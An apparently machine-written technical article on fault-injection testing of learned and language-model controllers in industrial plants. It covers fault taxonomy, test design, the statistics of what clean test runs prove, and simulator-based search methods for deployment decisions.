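# Fault injection and on-site failure testing of AI-controlled industrial systems

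## What is tested, and what it means to induce a failure

In refineries, power stations and large cooling plants, instruments measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and computers adjust valves, pumps and heaters to keep those quantities where the operator wants them. Engineers have traditionally written the rules that these computers follow. Some plants (meaning the physical process and the equipment under control) now give part of the job to a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training or from adaptation during operation. Testers can check such a controller by fault injection, which means introducing a chosen defect on purpose, such as a misreading sensor or a stopped pump, and watching how the controller and everything around it respond. The method is older than learned control and was developed in work on fault-tolerant computers, which is also the source of most of its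 vocabulary.

### The layers of a controlled plant

Sensors and actuators form the bottom layer. A sensor turns a physical quantity into a signal, and an actuator, such as a valve or a pump motor, turns a signal into a physical effect. Feedback loops sit directly above them. In a cooling plant that has to supply water at 20 °C, a loop compares the measured temperature with that target, the set point, and moves a valve to shrink the gap. The usual design is the proportional-integral (PI) controller. Its output is the sum of a term proportional to the present gap and a term that accumulates past gaps. The accumulating term keeps the valve moving until the reading matches the set point.

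A learned controller usually sits in the supervisory layer, where set points are chosen, standby pumps are started and alarms are handled. Human operators have traditionally done this work. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) documents one such arrangement in unusual detail. It simulates a hypothetical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone, with eight PI loops, 22 alarms and five pairs of duty and standby pumps. A language-model agent above the loops reads plant data and issues operator-level commands through defined tools. The agent can move a set point within a fixed range, change the production rate, start a standby pump or request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling. It cannot retune the loops or write directly to a valve.

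A plant with a learned controller also needs a fallback controller, a conventional one that takes over when someone switches the learned one off or overrules it. In *OperAItor* the PI loops largely fill this role. In most configurations, if a checking step rejects all of the agent's proposals, no new command goes out and the loops keep running at their current set points. Elsewhere the fallback may be an older supervisory program. The handover is worth testing separately because it tends to happen when the plant is already disturbed.

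The last layer is the safety instrumented system, a set of independent sensors, logic, and valves or breakers that brings the plant to a safe state whatever the controller does. The simulated acetone plant has eleven of these protective functions, or interlocks. One stops the heating and opens the vents at a reactor pressure of 4.00 bar, and another stops the plant at 4.35 bar. The agent cannot change these thresholds or bypass the interlocks.

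A command in this plant therefore passes through four stages. The feedback loop issues it, the supervisory layer may modify it, the safety system may override it, and the equipment carries it out as far as it can. An interlock may command a hydrogen vent to open fully while a fault holds the vent at 20% of its capacity, so correct protective logic produces the wrong physical result. The simulation makes the protection look more reliable than it would be in a real plant, because its interlocks read the true state of the simulated process, whereas real safety sensors can drift.

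### Kinds of learned controller

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the policy is the mapping from observations to actions, and a separate algorithm adjusts that mapping as rewards come in. *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out this distinction. If engineers switch off the adjusting algorithm before deployment, the policy is fixed and normally gives the same output for the same inputs, so a tester can repeat a result. It is still hard to predict how the policy will behave between tested points. An engineer can use a PI controller's equation to work out its response to a 3 °C sensor error from its responses to 2 °C and 4 °C errors, but cannot do the same for a network with many thousands of weights.

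If the adjusting algorithm stays on, the controller adapts while it runs, so a test result describes the controller as it was on the day of the test. The injected fault can also alter the controller, because the false readings enter the data it learns from. A second run of the same test therefore tests a changed controller, unless the testers save its parameters before the first run and restore them before the second.

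Language-model agents bring different problems. Their main attraction, according to *From Detection to Action* (2026), is that they can orchestrate control actions without a large task-specific dataset. But this leaves testers without a plant-specific training set that would show which conditions the model has seen before. Answers may also vary from run to run. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model, checking method and fault scenario once, and they caution that this does not establish reliability over repeated samples. They also stop the simulated clock while the model computes, whereas a real reactor would keep running.

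*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lists latency and model version management among the constraints on deployment. If a supplier replaces the underlying model, earlier tests were run on a controller that is no longer in use. The tutorial's design also puts an external validator between the model's proposals and the plant, so a test result applies only to the tested combination of model, plant knowledge and validator.

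### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

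If the temperature sensor in the cooling plant drifts until it reads 3 °C low, the drifted sensor is the fault. The fault is dormant while the control loop is out of service, because no calculation uses the reading. Once the loop runs, the controller stores a reading of 17 °C when the water is at 20 °C, and that false value is the error. The PI controller then cuts the cooling until the reading returns to 20 °C, by which time the water is at 23 °C. This is not yet a failure, because the plant's customers need water below 25 °C. If a learned controller then raises the set point to 23 °C to save electricity, which would be reasonable if the readings were correct, the water settles at 26 °C and the plant fails to meet its customers' requirement.

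Neither the drift nor the new set point would have done this alone. Many errors likewise cause no failure, as Avižienis and colleagues stress, which is why a fault-injection test can look uneventful while the plant is losing its margin. Whether something counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An instrument technician would say that a sensor that misreads by 3 °C has failed, but for the controller that failure is an external fault. A system can also meet its specification and still fail if the specification describes its function badly. This seems especially relevant to learned controllers, since a training reward is a kind of specification and may leave out something the operator cares about.

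### What an experiment has to specify

*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes a series of tests using four sets: the faults, the activations (the inputs and workload that exercise the system while a fault is present), the readouts, and the measures computed from them. *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on instrumentation and control (I&C) systems, breaks a single experiment into six parameters: the set of external inputs, and the fault's type, location, value, time of onset and duration.

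For an industrial plant, this means four entries in the test plan. The table shows them for the drifting temperature sensor, with invented numbers, and for a pressure-sensor test from *OperAItor*.

| Entry | Cooling plant (invented) | Acetone plant in *OperAItor* |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Supply sensor reads 3 °C low from minute 10 to the end of the test | Reactor pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar low from minute 10 to minute 207.5 |
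| Operating state | Hot afternoon, high load, learned controller active | Nominal production, 100 kmol of feed an hour |
| Record | Drifted reading, a separate reference thermometer, all commands and alarms | Plant stops, economic score, issued and rejected commands, decision time |
| Pass criterion | Reference thermometer stays below 25 °C and an alarm sounds within 15 minutes | No plant stop before minute 267.5 |

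For a running plant, the test plan also needs an abort limit, a preset value at which the testers stop the test and hand control of the plant to the fallback controller.

The operating state matters because an injected fault tests nothing unless the system's operation activates it. Arlat and colleagues express pass criteria as statements that are true or false of each run. In one of their examples, a system counts as fail-safe if the fault did not activate or the system signalled an error. A run in which a valve sticks while it has no reason to move would therefore pass. A tester could collect any number of passes by injecting faults into idle components, so the record has to show whether each fault became active.

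The length of the observation matters just as much. If no agent acts and the fault is left in place, a trip of the acetone plant's reflux pump, which returns liquid to the top of the distillation column, stops the plant after 6.9 minutes. The low-reading pressure sensor also stops the plant, but only after 187.5 minutes, and the shutdown comes from a high liquid level at the bottom of the column, not from the pressure interlock. A tester who watched for two hours would have recorded the sensor fault as a pass. Arlat and colleagues point out that when nothing has happened by the end of the observation period, the tester cannot tell whether the response is late or will never come.

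The record must include the true state of the plant as well as what the controller received. Vyas and Mercangöz take the true state directly from their simulator and compute their scores from it. An on-site test needs a second thermometer to measure it.

Fault injection shows what a system does once a fault has occurred, such as a sensor drifting. This includes the system's fault coverage, the probability that it handles a fault correctly given that the fault has occurred. Even a well-specified experiment does not measure how often the fault occurs, and the NRC study lists the belief that fault injection estimates failure rates as a common misconception. The frequency of sensor drift, for example, comes from field data.

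### False signals and failed components

A tester can give the cooling plant a drifting sensor either by subtracting 3 °C from the reading in software, before it reaches the controller, or by installing a sensor that reads 3 °C low. The software offset is easy to apply, exact and quick to remove. It can still cause harm, because the controller acts on the false reading and the water actually warms up.

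For a single drifting sensor, the two methods are similar, but where the fault is injected still matters. If the high-temperature alarm uses the same sensor, real drift gives both the controller and the alarm a wrong value. An offset added at the controller's input leaves the alarm with the correct value, so the test is easier than the real event. The test also skips the wiring and any self-checks inside the sensor.

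A stopped pump is much harder to fake. When the reflux pump trips in the acetone plant, the reflux flow falls, the top of the column warms and the product becomes less pure. If a tester sets only the flow reading to zero while the pump keeps running, the controller receives a combination of readings that no stopped pump would produce. A controller that compares many signals may well correctly treat this as a faulty flow meter. Vyas and Mercangöz use a monitor of roughly this sort, a statistical model of how 42 signals normally vary together. In a separate test, it confirmed the pressure-sensor fault within a minute, chiefly because the biased reading no longer fitted the others. To test a pump failure, the tester would have to either stop the pump or falsify every affected reading consistently and in real time, which in practice takes a simulator of the plant.

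Testers can also inject faults inside the controller's hardware, for example by corrupting a processor's memory. According to the NRC study, the injecting device should not disturb the system's timing or require changes to the system. Otherwise the tester is examining a modified controller. The same problem applies to signal injection.

### Where tests happen, and who runs them

A simulation lets testers induce any failure as often as they like, but its results are only as good as its plant and fault models. A bench test uses real control hardware. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a type of bench test, the real controller exchanges signals in real time with a simulated plant. In a factory acceptance test, the supplier demonstrates the assembled control system to the buyer before shipping it, usually without the real process attached. An on-site test uses the installed plant, with its actual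 wiring, settings and worn valves. Each of these stages is more realistic than the one before, but the consequences of a mistake are also more serious.

Avižienis and colleagues say development ends with the decision that a system has passed all its acceptance tests. They treat every later modification as maintenance, and maintenance as a development process. On that reading, retraining a controller puts its acceptance back in question, and a controller that adapts continuously is always partly in development.

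Developers, operators and independent auditors have different knowledge, access and incentives. Developers have access to the controller's internals, but may favour the faults they had in mind when they designed the system. Operators know how the equipment misbehaves, such as which valves stick, but they lose production if a test goes badly. Auditors have less stake in a good result but usually the least access, so they may have to work with the controller's inputs and outputs or rely on records from developers and operators.

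### Failure modes without a list

An engineer can list the ways a pump can fail before testing one: the motor trips, a bearing seizes, a seal leaks, the suction line blocks, or the impeller wears until the pump turns but delivers too little. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) extends this list to every component and records how each failure affects the system. Testers can then use the resulting table to choose which faults to inject. Vyas and Mercangöz have such a list for their plant, a library of 18 fault mechanisms, and their test campaign includes ten of them. All 18 are faults in the equipment, the instruments or the process, not in the language model.

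There is no agreed list of faults to inject into a trained network. Even for ordinary digital control, the NRC study names unknown failure modes as an open issue and describes fault models for safety-critical software as still evolving in 2012. General taxonomies are of limited help. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including the phase of origin and whether the fault persists, and arrive at 31 likely combinations. A gap in the training data would fit among the human-made development faults, but a tester can't work out from that label what to inject. Unlike a seized bearing, which has a location, a training gap is spread across the network's weights and appears only as a bad action under some conditions. For agents, Vyas and Mercangöz mention outcomes whose causes remain open: blaming the wrong fault, choosing unsuitable actions, and issuing commands that are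 valid in themselves but wrong for the plant's current state.

A test campaign can examine fairly thoroughly how a learned controller copes with broken equipment, but much less thoroughly how the controller itself might fail when the equipment is working. Testers can partly work around this by injecting the effect of a controller failure without its cause. They overwrite the controller's output with a frozen value, an extreme value, or a plausible but harmful sequence, and check that the fallback controller and the safety instrumented system keep the plant safe. This tests the safeguards around the network but doesn't show when the network would produce such outputs.

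Automated search can look for some of those conditions. *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning* uses a learning program that varies the faults in a simulated system until the system violates a safety requirement. In two case studies on driver-assistance systems, the program found more failures, and more severe ones, than random injection did. The method can treat a learned component as a black box if the program can access the signals around it. Engineers still have to supply the library of fault models that the program searches, and the paper assumes that this library is representative.

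## What a limited number of induced failures can prove

Suppose testers inject twelve faults into a cooling plant run by a learned controller, and the plant supplies cold enough water every time. This result rules out a controller that mishandles most faults, but not one that mishandles a fifth of them. To claim more, the testers need more tests or some other reason to trust the controller. They also need the injected faults to resemble those that will occur in service, which is hard to arrange.

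### From coverage to a failure rate

Let c stand for fault coverage, the share of faults that the system handles correctly. If faults arrive at a rate λ, then

dangerous failure rate = λ × (1 − c).

A plant with ten faults a year and 95% coverage would average about one dangerous failure every two years. The rate of dangerous failures is proportional to 1 − c, where c is the coverage, so a drop in coverage from 99% to 98% doubles it.

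The formula counts only failures that begin with one of the faults in λ. Neither term includes failures in which a learned controller outputs a harmful set point while all the equipment is working properly.

The formula also treats faults as arriving one at a time. Arlat and colleagues correct for a second fault that arrives while the system is still handling the first, which in their model makes the system fail. To a first approximation, coverage falls by the rate of second faults multiplied by the mean handling time. The correction is negligible in a computer that recovers within seconds, but it matters more in a plant, where handling a fault can take a whole shift. At ten faults a year and eight hours each, coverage falls by about 0.9 percentage points. It falls further if faults cluster, as they might when a heatwave strains several pumps at once.

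### What a run of clean tests rules out

Write p for 1 − c, the probability that the system mishandles a fault. If the tests are independent and share the same p, then n tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 22%, twelve clean tests in a row happen about one time in twenty. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would make the observed clean run rarer than that. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving gives the largest value that survives:

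p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For larger n this is close to 3/n. The last column of the table shows how long the tests would take in real time if each lasted 267.5 minutes, the length of the pressure-sensor test that Vyas and Mercangöz ran on their simulated acetone plant.

| Clean tests | Highest failure probability left open at 95% confidence | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 2 days |
| 59 | 5% | 11 days |
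| 299 | 1% | 56 days |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.5 years |

The 95% describes the test procedure. A controller whose true failure probability is exactly at the limit would pass such a series 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular controller is better than the limit, which can't be calculated without a prior belief. If one of 59 tests fails, the limit rises from 5% to 7.8%, and getting back to 5% takes 93 tests in total with no further failures.

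A test doesn't count towards n if the injected fault stays dormant, so if that happens in three of twelve tests, n is nine and the limit rises from 22% to 28%. Identical repeats don't add to n either, so if a fixed policy runs in a simulator with no randomness, 59 repeats of the same sensor drift from the same starting state count as one test. Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both the faults and the operating conditions at random from those the system is expected to meet in service, and the formula assumes this too. A dozen tests that an engineer picked by hand may be excellent for finding defects, but the 22% limit doesn't strictly apply to them.

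If a plant test counts every uneventful run as a pass, stopping too early makes its results too optimistic. Arlat and colleagues count a fault as covered only once they observe the right response, so stopping too early makes their estimate pessimistic.

Arlat and colleagues tested a network of four computers built by Delta-4, a European project on fault-tolerant distributed computing. The network was supposed to keep working if one computer went wrong. In almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, they forced the pins of chips on one computer's network card to zero or one. Early versions tolerated 85% and 90% of the active faults. The final version tolerated all but 18 of 4,019, a coverage of 99.55%, with 95% confidence limits of 99.34% and 99.70%. None of those 4,019 faults knocked out exactly two healthy computers, but they still put the upper limit for that event at 0.07%, the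 same value the formula above gives.

They then used the coverage in a model of the whole network. Under optimistic assumptions about multiple dropouts, the network's estimated mean time to first failure was 2,000 times that of a single computer. This factor ranged from 800 to 4,000 as they varied the coverage between its confidence limits. So more than 4,000 tests on one configuration still left a fivefold uncertainty about its reliability.

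### Why the mix of faults matters

Testers tend to inject the faults that are convenient. Stopping a pump takes one command and the result is visible in minutes, while a drifting sensor can take hours to do any harm. Suppose a campaign includes 50 pump trips, all handled, and five sensor drifts, one of which leads to a failure. The raw score is 54 out of 55, or 98%. If drifts make up 70% of the real faults in this plant and pump trips 30%, the weighted coverage is

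0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100% = 86%.

The estimated share of mishandled faults has risen from about 2% to 14% without any new tests. The corresponding coverage estimate of 86% is itself uncertain, because the figure for drifts rests on only five tests. The controller failed one of them, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 66%. Even if the controller handles every pump trip, the weighted coverage could be as low as 54%, so the next tests should focus on drifts.

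Statisticians call this approach stratified sampling. Testers divide the faults into classes, sample each class separately and combine the results with the right weights. Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996) applied it to fault injection in *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*. Confidence limits for the combined figure are hard to calculate because the usual normal approximation becomes doubtful when a class contains few failures or none. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) worked out limits that don't use this approximation in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*. Of the three statistics they considered, only one was practical to compute, and it was often more conservative than the other two.

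Weighting coverage estimates by how often each operating condition occurs gives the wrong overall figure when faults are more common in some conditions than in others. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) describes this error for systems where one part does the work and another checks it. Suppose a plant spends 10% of its time starting up, with a coverage of 60%, and the rest in normal operation, with a coverage of 99%. Weighting by time gives 95%, but if half of all faults occur during start-up, the correct figure is just under 80%. Popov and Strigini show that the error can go in either direction, so the time-weighted figure isn't a safe bound.

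They also conclude, more generally, that coverage can in principle take any value from 0 to 1 if the mix of faults or the pattern of use changes between the test and real operation. They consider the extremes unlikely, but a coverage figure applied to a new setting needs an argument about how large the error might be, and they think published assessments usually lack one.

The strength of that argument depends on the type of fault. For computer errors caused by cosmic rays, testers can expose the machine to stronger radiation with the same mix of particles and the same spatial pattern. Faults then come faster, but there is no particular reason to think they are of a different kind, unless they come so fast that they overlap. Sensor drifts with sizes and speeds taken from a plant's maintenance records would be a reasonable industrial counterpart. The argument is much weaker for design faults,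 because testers who plant artificial bugs in a program have little reason to believe that the system's safeguards would catch its real bugs equally often. Popov and Strigini point out that the best of several competing products could come last in a comparison based on planted bugs, simply because its artificial bugs happened to be harder to handle.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

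The two classic results on this question date from 1993 and concern software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) count industrial plant control among the life-critical uses. They consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years, on average, to produce the first failure, and a single failure is hardly enough for a good estimate.

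Finding and fixing bugs doesn't get around this. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% over six rounds of repair. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs a second the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to show up. Testing tends to find frequent bugs early, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

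Fault injection partly solves the problem of demonstrating a very low failure rate, because testers don't have to wait for faults to occur. Suppose a plant has about one relevant fault a year, or 10⁻⁴ an hour, and the goal is a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour. The share of mishandled faults then has to stay below 10⁻⁵, and showing this takes about 300,000 tests with no mishandled fault. At five minutes per test, as for Delta-4, that is nearly three years of continuous testing, whereas waiting for the same number of faults to occur naturally would take about 300,000 years. Three years is still far longer than a site would allow, and the tests cover only the faults on the list. *A variance-reduction technique via fault-expansion for fault-coverage estimation* gives the same order of magnitude, more than 100,000 data points for a coverage of 1 − 10⁻⁵, and proposes grouping equivalent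 faults to reduce that number.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, and it matters for supervisory control. In their example, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 32 years if the system receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second. Testing becomes quite practical with a more modest reliability target. A controller that makes one decision an hour and may fail once in 100,000 hours would need about 100,000 simulated decisions to show a failure, which would take about twelve days at ten seconds each. They warn that slower systems usually need more computing time per input, and that someone or something also has to judge whether each answer was right. For a plant, only a simulator can run this fast, so the simulator's errors carry over into the estimate.

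Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion about it should put the probability of its surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A controller that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 10% chance of lasting another year. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of lasting another billion.

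### What earlier evidence can add

By the time a controller is installed in a refinery, its developers already have some evidence about its reliability. They know its design, may have used the same method elsewhere, and have presumably seen it do well in simulations. A Bayesian analysis can include this evidence as a prior distribution over the failure probability, then update that distribution with the test results.

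The obvious objection is that people will choose a flattering prior. One response is to ask for very little and assume the worst about everything else. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from an expert who makes a claim about a probability of failure, and they treat the remaining doubt as unavoidable. Say an expert is 90% confident that a controller mishandles at most 1% of faults, and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the other 10% of belief belongs to a controller that mishandles every fault. The probability of mishandling the next fault is then at most

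0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

Twelve passed tests would rule out a controller that always fails. The worst case then becomes a failure probability of about 9%, which is low enough that the controller would pass all twelve tests a third of the time, but still high enough to matter. With that value, Bayes' rule lowers the worst-case probability of failure on the next fault to 1.3%. For an expert with only 50% confidence in the same claim, it would be 3.2%.

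For comparison, someone who began by considering every failure probability equally likely would arrive at 1 in 14, or 7%, after the same twelve tests. So prior evidence can add a lot of support to a modest claim. Most of the improvement comes from the expert's opinion, though, and the calculation assumes that the 90% is justified, that the tests are a fair sample of real faults, and that the expert didn't form the opinion by looking at those same tests.

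Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical that experts can justify strong priors for complex software. They consider a development method that has succeeded on all of its n previous projects. If nothing else is known about the method, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a supplier with five good installations that is about 86%, and even this assumes the sixth plant is like the others. They find that combining a good track record with a long failure-free test helps, but not dramatically. In their example, the system needs a median time to failure of a million hours and is tested for a thousand. An assessor would have to believe the million-hour figure before the test to believe it afterwards. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Part 7 of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, also acknowledges that very high reliability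 is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

The two positions are partly compatible, because the value of testing depends on the failure rate the plant owner needs to rule out. An owner who wants to know whether a controller mishandles more than a few per cent of faults can learn something useful from a few dozen tests and a prior that fairly reflects existing knowledge. If the limit is one in a million, nearly all of the confidence has to come from outside the tests, for instance from a safety instrumented system that doesn't depend on the controller at all.

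### What changes when the controller is learned

All of this applies to any control system, but a learned controller makes several of the assumptions harder to satisfy, starting with the list of faults. The weights in the earlier example, 70% drifts and 30% pump trips, came from counting equipment failures, and nobody has comparable counts for the ways a trained network fails.

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to an inventory. It reviews 160 papers and code repositories and compares reported failures with the faults that existing tools can inject. At the level of the AI service, which users and other systems interact with, the tools covered seven of nine failure types. They did not cover defective code or configuration faults, which include running an outdated model, as when an operator loads last month's policy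 by mistake. At the level of the model, the tools covered all ten types, but five depended on a single tool, DeepCrime, which deliberately introduces mistakes into a network's training, such as a wrong learning rate or corrupted labels.

The survey's ten ticks out of ten mean only that some tool can produce a fault of each type. They don't show whether the injected faults resemble real ones or occur in realistic proportions, which is the same objection Popov and Strigini raised to artificial bugs. The survey also covers AI software in general, not plant controllers. It reports that ChatGPT had 173 outages in 2023, or about one every two days, which testers of language-model agents could use as a rough fault rate. An agent that relies on a hosted model is therefore likely to lose access to it fairly often, and testers can easily inject this fault.

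A controller's behaviour can also change abruptly between similar inputs, so passing a severe test doesn't show that it will handle milder faults. If a steel beam holds a load heavier than any it will carry in use, engineers can conclude that it will hold smaller ones. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software generally lacks this continuity, and that it fails because of odd combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. Much the same is true of learned controllers. Most neural networks are mathematically continuous, but their outputs can change very steeply, and a decision such as whether to start a standby pump switches from no to yes with nothing in between. A larger fault may even be easier to handle. A plausibility check might take less than a minute to catch a sensor that reads 8 °C low, but miss a 3 °C error for hours. Testers therefore have to sample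 the size, speed and timing of each fault as well as its type.

A controller's recent history complicates the sampling further. Butler and Finelli's formula assumes a constant probability of failure per input, and they note that a probability that varies over time would require even more testing. Many learned controllers carry information from one decision to the next, such as the internal state of a recurrent network or the log of earlier actions included in a language-model agent's input. Popov and Strigini correctly count internal state as part of the input, but this makes the space to sample enormous. A controller that handles a drifting sensor ten minutes after a restart may not do so after three weeks of continuous running and two earlier alarms. Tests run back to back are not independent, because each one starts with state left over from the previous one. Resetting the controller before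 every test, as Arlat and colleagues reset their crashed computers, makes the tests independent, but the results then describe only a freshly started controller.

Retraining weakens old evidence the most. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same problem in ordinary bug fixes. A fix may introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on how bad that fault could be. To trust the repaired program as much as the old one, somebody has to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. Their argument concerns conventional software, where a fix usually changes a few lines. Retraining can change every weight in a network at once, so the argument seems to apply with more force, although this is an analogy and not a measurement of how much coverage changes.

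A controller that performs better on its own can make the plant less safe. In an invented example, the old version mishandles 4% of faults and the interlocks catch 95% of those cases, which leaves 0.2% of all faults uncaught. After retraining, the controller mishandles only 2%, but its new mistakes are harder to detect and the interlocks catch just 80% of them. That leaves 0.4% uncaught, twice as many as before. Popov and Strigini show that this effect is possible in any system of this type, because a safeguard's coverage depends on which errors it has to catch. Retraining the controller therefore also takes some of the value from earlier tests of the interlocks, even if the interlocks haven't changed.

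The natural remedy is to rerun the old tests on the new version. This works if the tests were a fair sample and the developers have not trained on them. Adding the failed cases to the training data is sensible engineering, but a pass on those cases then shows only that the controller has learned them, so the testers need to draw new faults. The testing must also be repeated after each retraining. A plant that retrains monthly and wants to keep the 5% limit needs 59 tests without a failure every month, which would take eleven days if run in real time at the acetone plant's pace.

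## Faults injected into simulated plants

Repeating a test series after every retraining is much cheaper in a simulator than on real equipment. Vyas and Mercangöz ran a small language model through 100 fault tests on their simulated acetone plant for $1.58 in fees to the model's supplier. Testers can also restore a simulated plant to exactly the same state before each run and inject faults that no site operator would allow, such as a condenser losing most of its cooling. They still have to decide which faults to inject and how far the results apply to a real plant.

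### Choosing the faults

Many researchers choose faults from a fixed list. The best-known list is the set of 21 numbered disturbances in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant from 1993. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 52 measured variables and 12 that the controller can change, and each test covers 48 hours of plant time. A shared list lets different groups compare results, because disturbance 4 is the same event in every laboratory. But developers get to know the list, and a controller tuned on those 21 disturbances may do well on them and badly on a new one, or on a milder version of one it has passed.

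Vyas and Mercangöz point out that benchmarks of this kind don't necessarily include standby equipment, alarm handling, limits on what an operator may do, or independent interlocks. An agent that does an operator's job needs all of these, so they built their own simulated plant and wrote their own list of faults.

Random injection draws the type, size and timing of each fault from a probability distribution. If that distribution resembles the faults that occur in service, the results can support the coverage estimates in the previous section. But when a controller rarely fails, most random runs end without a failure and testers learn little from them.

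Falsification is a more directed method. Testers write down a formal requirement and let an optimiser search for a fault that violates it. For the acetone plant, the requirement might be that reactor pressure stays below 4.35 bar, the level at which an interlock stops the plant. Each run then gets a number, usually called its robustness:

robustness = 4.35 bar − highest pressure during the run.

A negative robustness value means the search has found a violation. Suppose the pressure controller holds its reading at 3.0 bar. If the sensor reads 0.4 bar low, the true pressure settles at 3.4 bar and the robustness is 0.95. If it reads 0.8 bar low, the robustness falls to 0.55. Both runs would pass a pass/fail test, but the drop in robustness indicates that larger errors bring the plant closer to the limit, so the optimiser tries a larger error next.

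The search detects only violations of the requirements it is given. With only the pressure requirement, it would not flag the 1.2 bar sensor error from the first section, which shut the plant down through a high liquid level. Testers can add requirements for levels and temperatures and take the lowest robustness among them, provided they put the values on a common scale. For example, Vyas and Mercangöz set each margin to 1 at normal operation and 0 at the limit in one of their safety checks.

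Testers can also train a second learning program to cause failures, as in the driver-assistance study described in the first section. This program observes the simulated plant, chooses a fault, and receives a reward when the plant moves towards a violation. Its main advantage over a one-off search is that it can learn when to inject a fault, such as waiting until a tank is nearly full before sticking the outlet valve. But training takes many runs, and unless the reward penalises unlikely faults, the program may settle on combinations of faults that would never happen.

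Falsification and trained testers find examples of failure, but they don't measure how often failure occurs, because they concentrate on bad conditions by design. A controller that fails in 30 of 100 search runs might still handle 99.9% of the faults it meets in service.

### One search loop, step by step

Jang and colleagues use a search to help decide whether a trained reinforcement-learning policy is fit to run a plant. One of their two test cases is a proprietary simulator of a paper machine, with 18 sensors, three actuators and runs of eight hours. The policy has to keep the paper's weight within 2% of target and its moisture within 1.5%. The paper treats these as safety constraints, although they describe product quality. Each point in the search is a combination of sensor noise, actuator delay and drift, and each simulated run receives a score:

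score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time).

Tail risk summarises the worst 5% of outcomes, and recovery time is a fraction of the run's length. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. For example, a run with a violation rate of 10%, a tail risk of 0.3 and a recovery time of 20% would score 0.82 and just pass.

The loop begins with 50 simulated combinations. From their scores, the program fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ for every combination it hasn't tried. It then ranks the untried combinations by

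priority = −|μ − 0.8| + 2σ + γw.

The first term raises the priority of combinations near the boundary between passing and failing, and the second raises the priority of those where the prediction is uncertain. The weight w is higher for conditions that are common in the deployment contract, a written description of what the policy must handle. Here the contract is 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions. The factor γ rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search. The program simulates the combination with the highest priority, adds the result to its data, updates the model and reranks the rest.

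The following table works through one round with invented values, at γ = 0.5.

| Candidate | Predicted score μ | Uncertainty σ | Weight w | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise, short delay | 0.82 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| Moderate noise, rare drift | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Heavy noise, long delay | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The program would simulate mild noise with a short delay before the rare drift, even though the drift lies exactly on the boundary and is more uncertain. It would simulate heavy noise with a long delay last, because the model already predicts a clear failure there.

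This search needed about 150 runs to reach the target for wrong deployment decisions, while random sampling needed more than 300. Adaptive stress testing, which typically trains a tester by reinforcement learning, needed 280. An older search that also aims at the boundary, but without the contract weighting, needed 185. Much of the reduction from random sampling therefore seems to come from searching near the boundary, and the weighting cuts the number of runs by another 18%.

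The weighting also means that the search may spend little time on rare but dangerous combinations. Under the paper's scaling, the γw term can reach 10 late in the search, while the other terms together add at most 2. This is defensible for testing how a policy will perform under its contract, but an engineer looking for the worst possible outcome would want a different formula.

### Deploy, reject or fall back

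After the search, a small neural network uses the results to predict the policy's probability of failure. The method deploys the policy if this prediction plus a margin for error is at most 5%, and rejects it if the prediction alone exceeds 5%. In between, the method abstains and a conventional controller runs the plant. With a margin of 2%, the method would deploy a policy with a predicted failure probability of 2%, abstain on one at 4%, and reject one at 7%.

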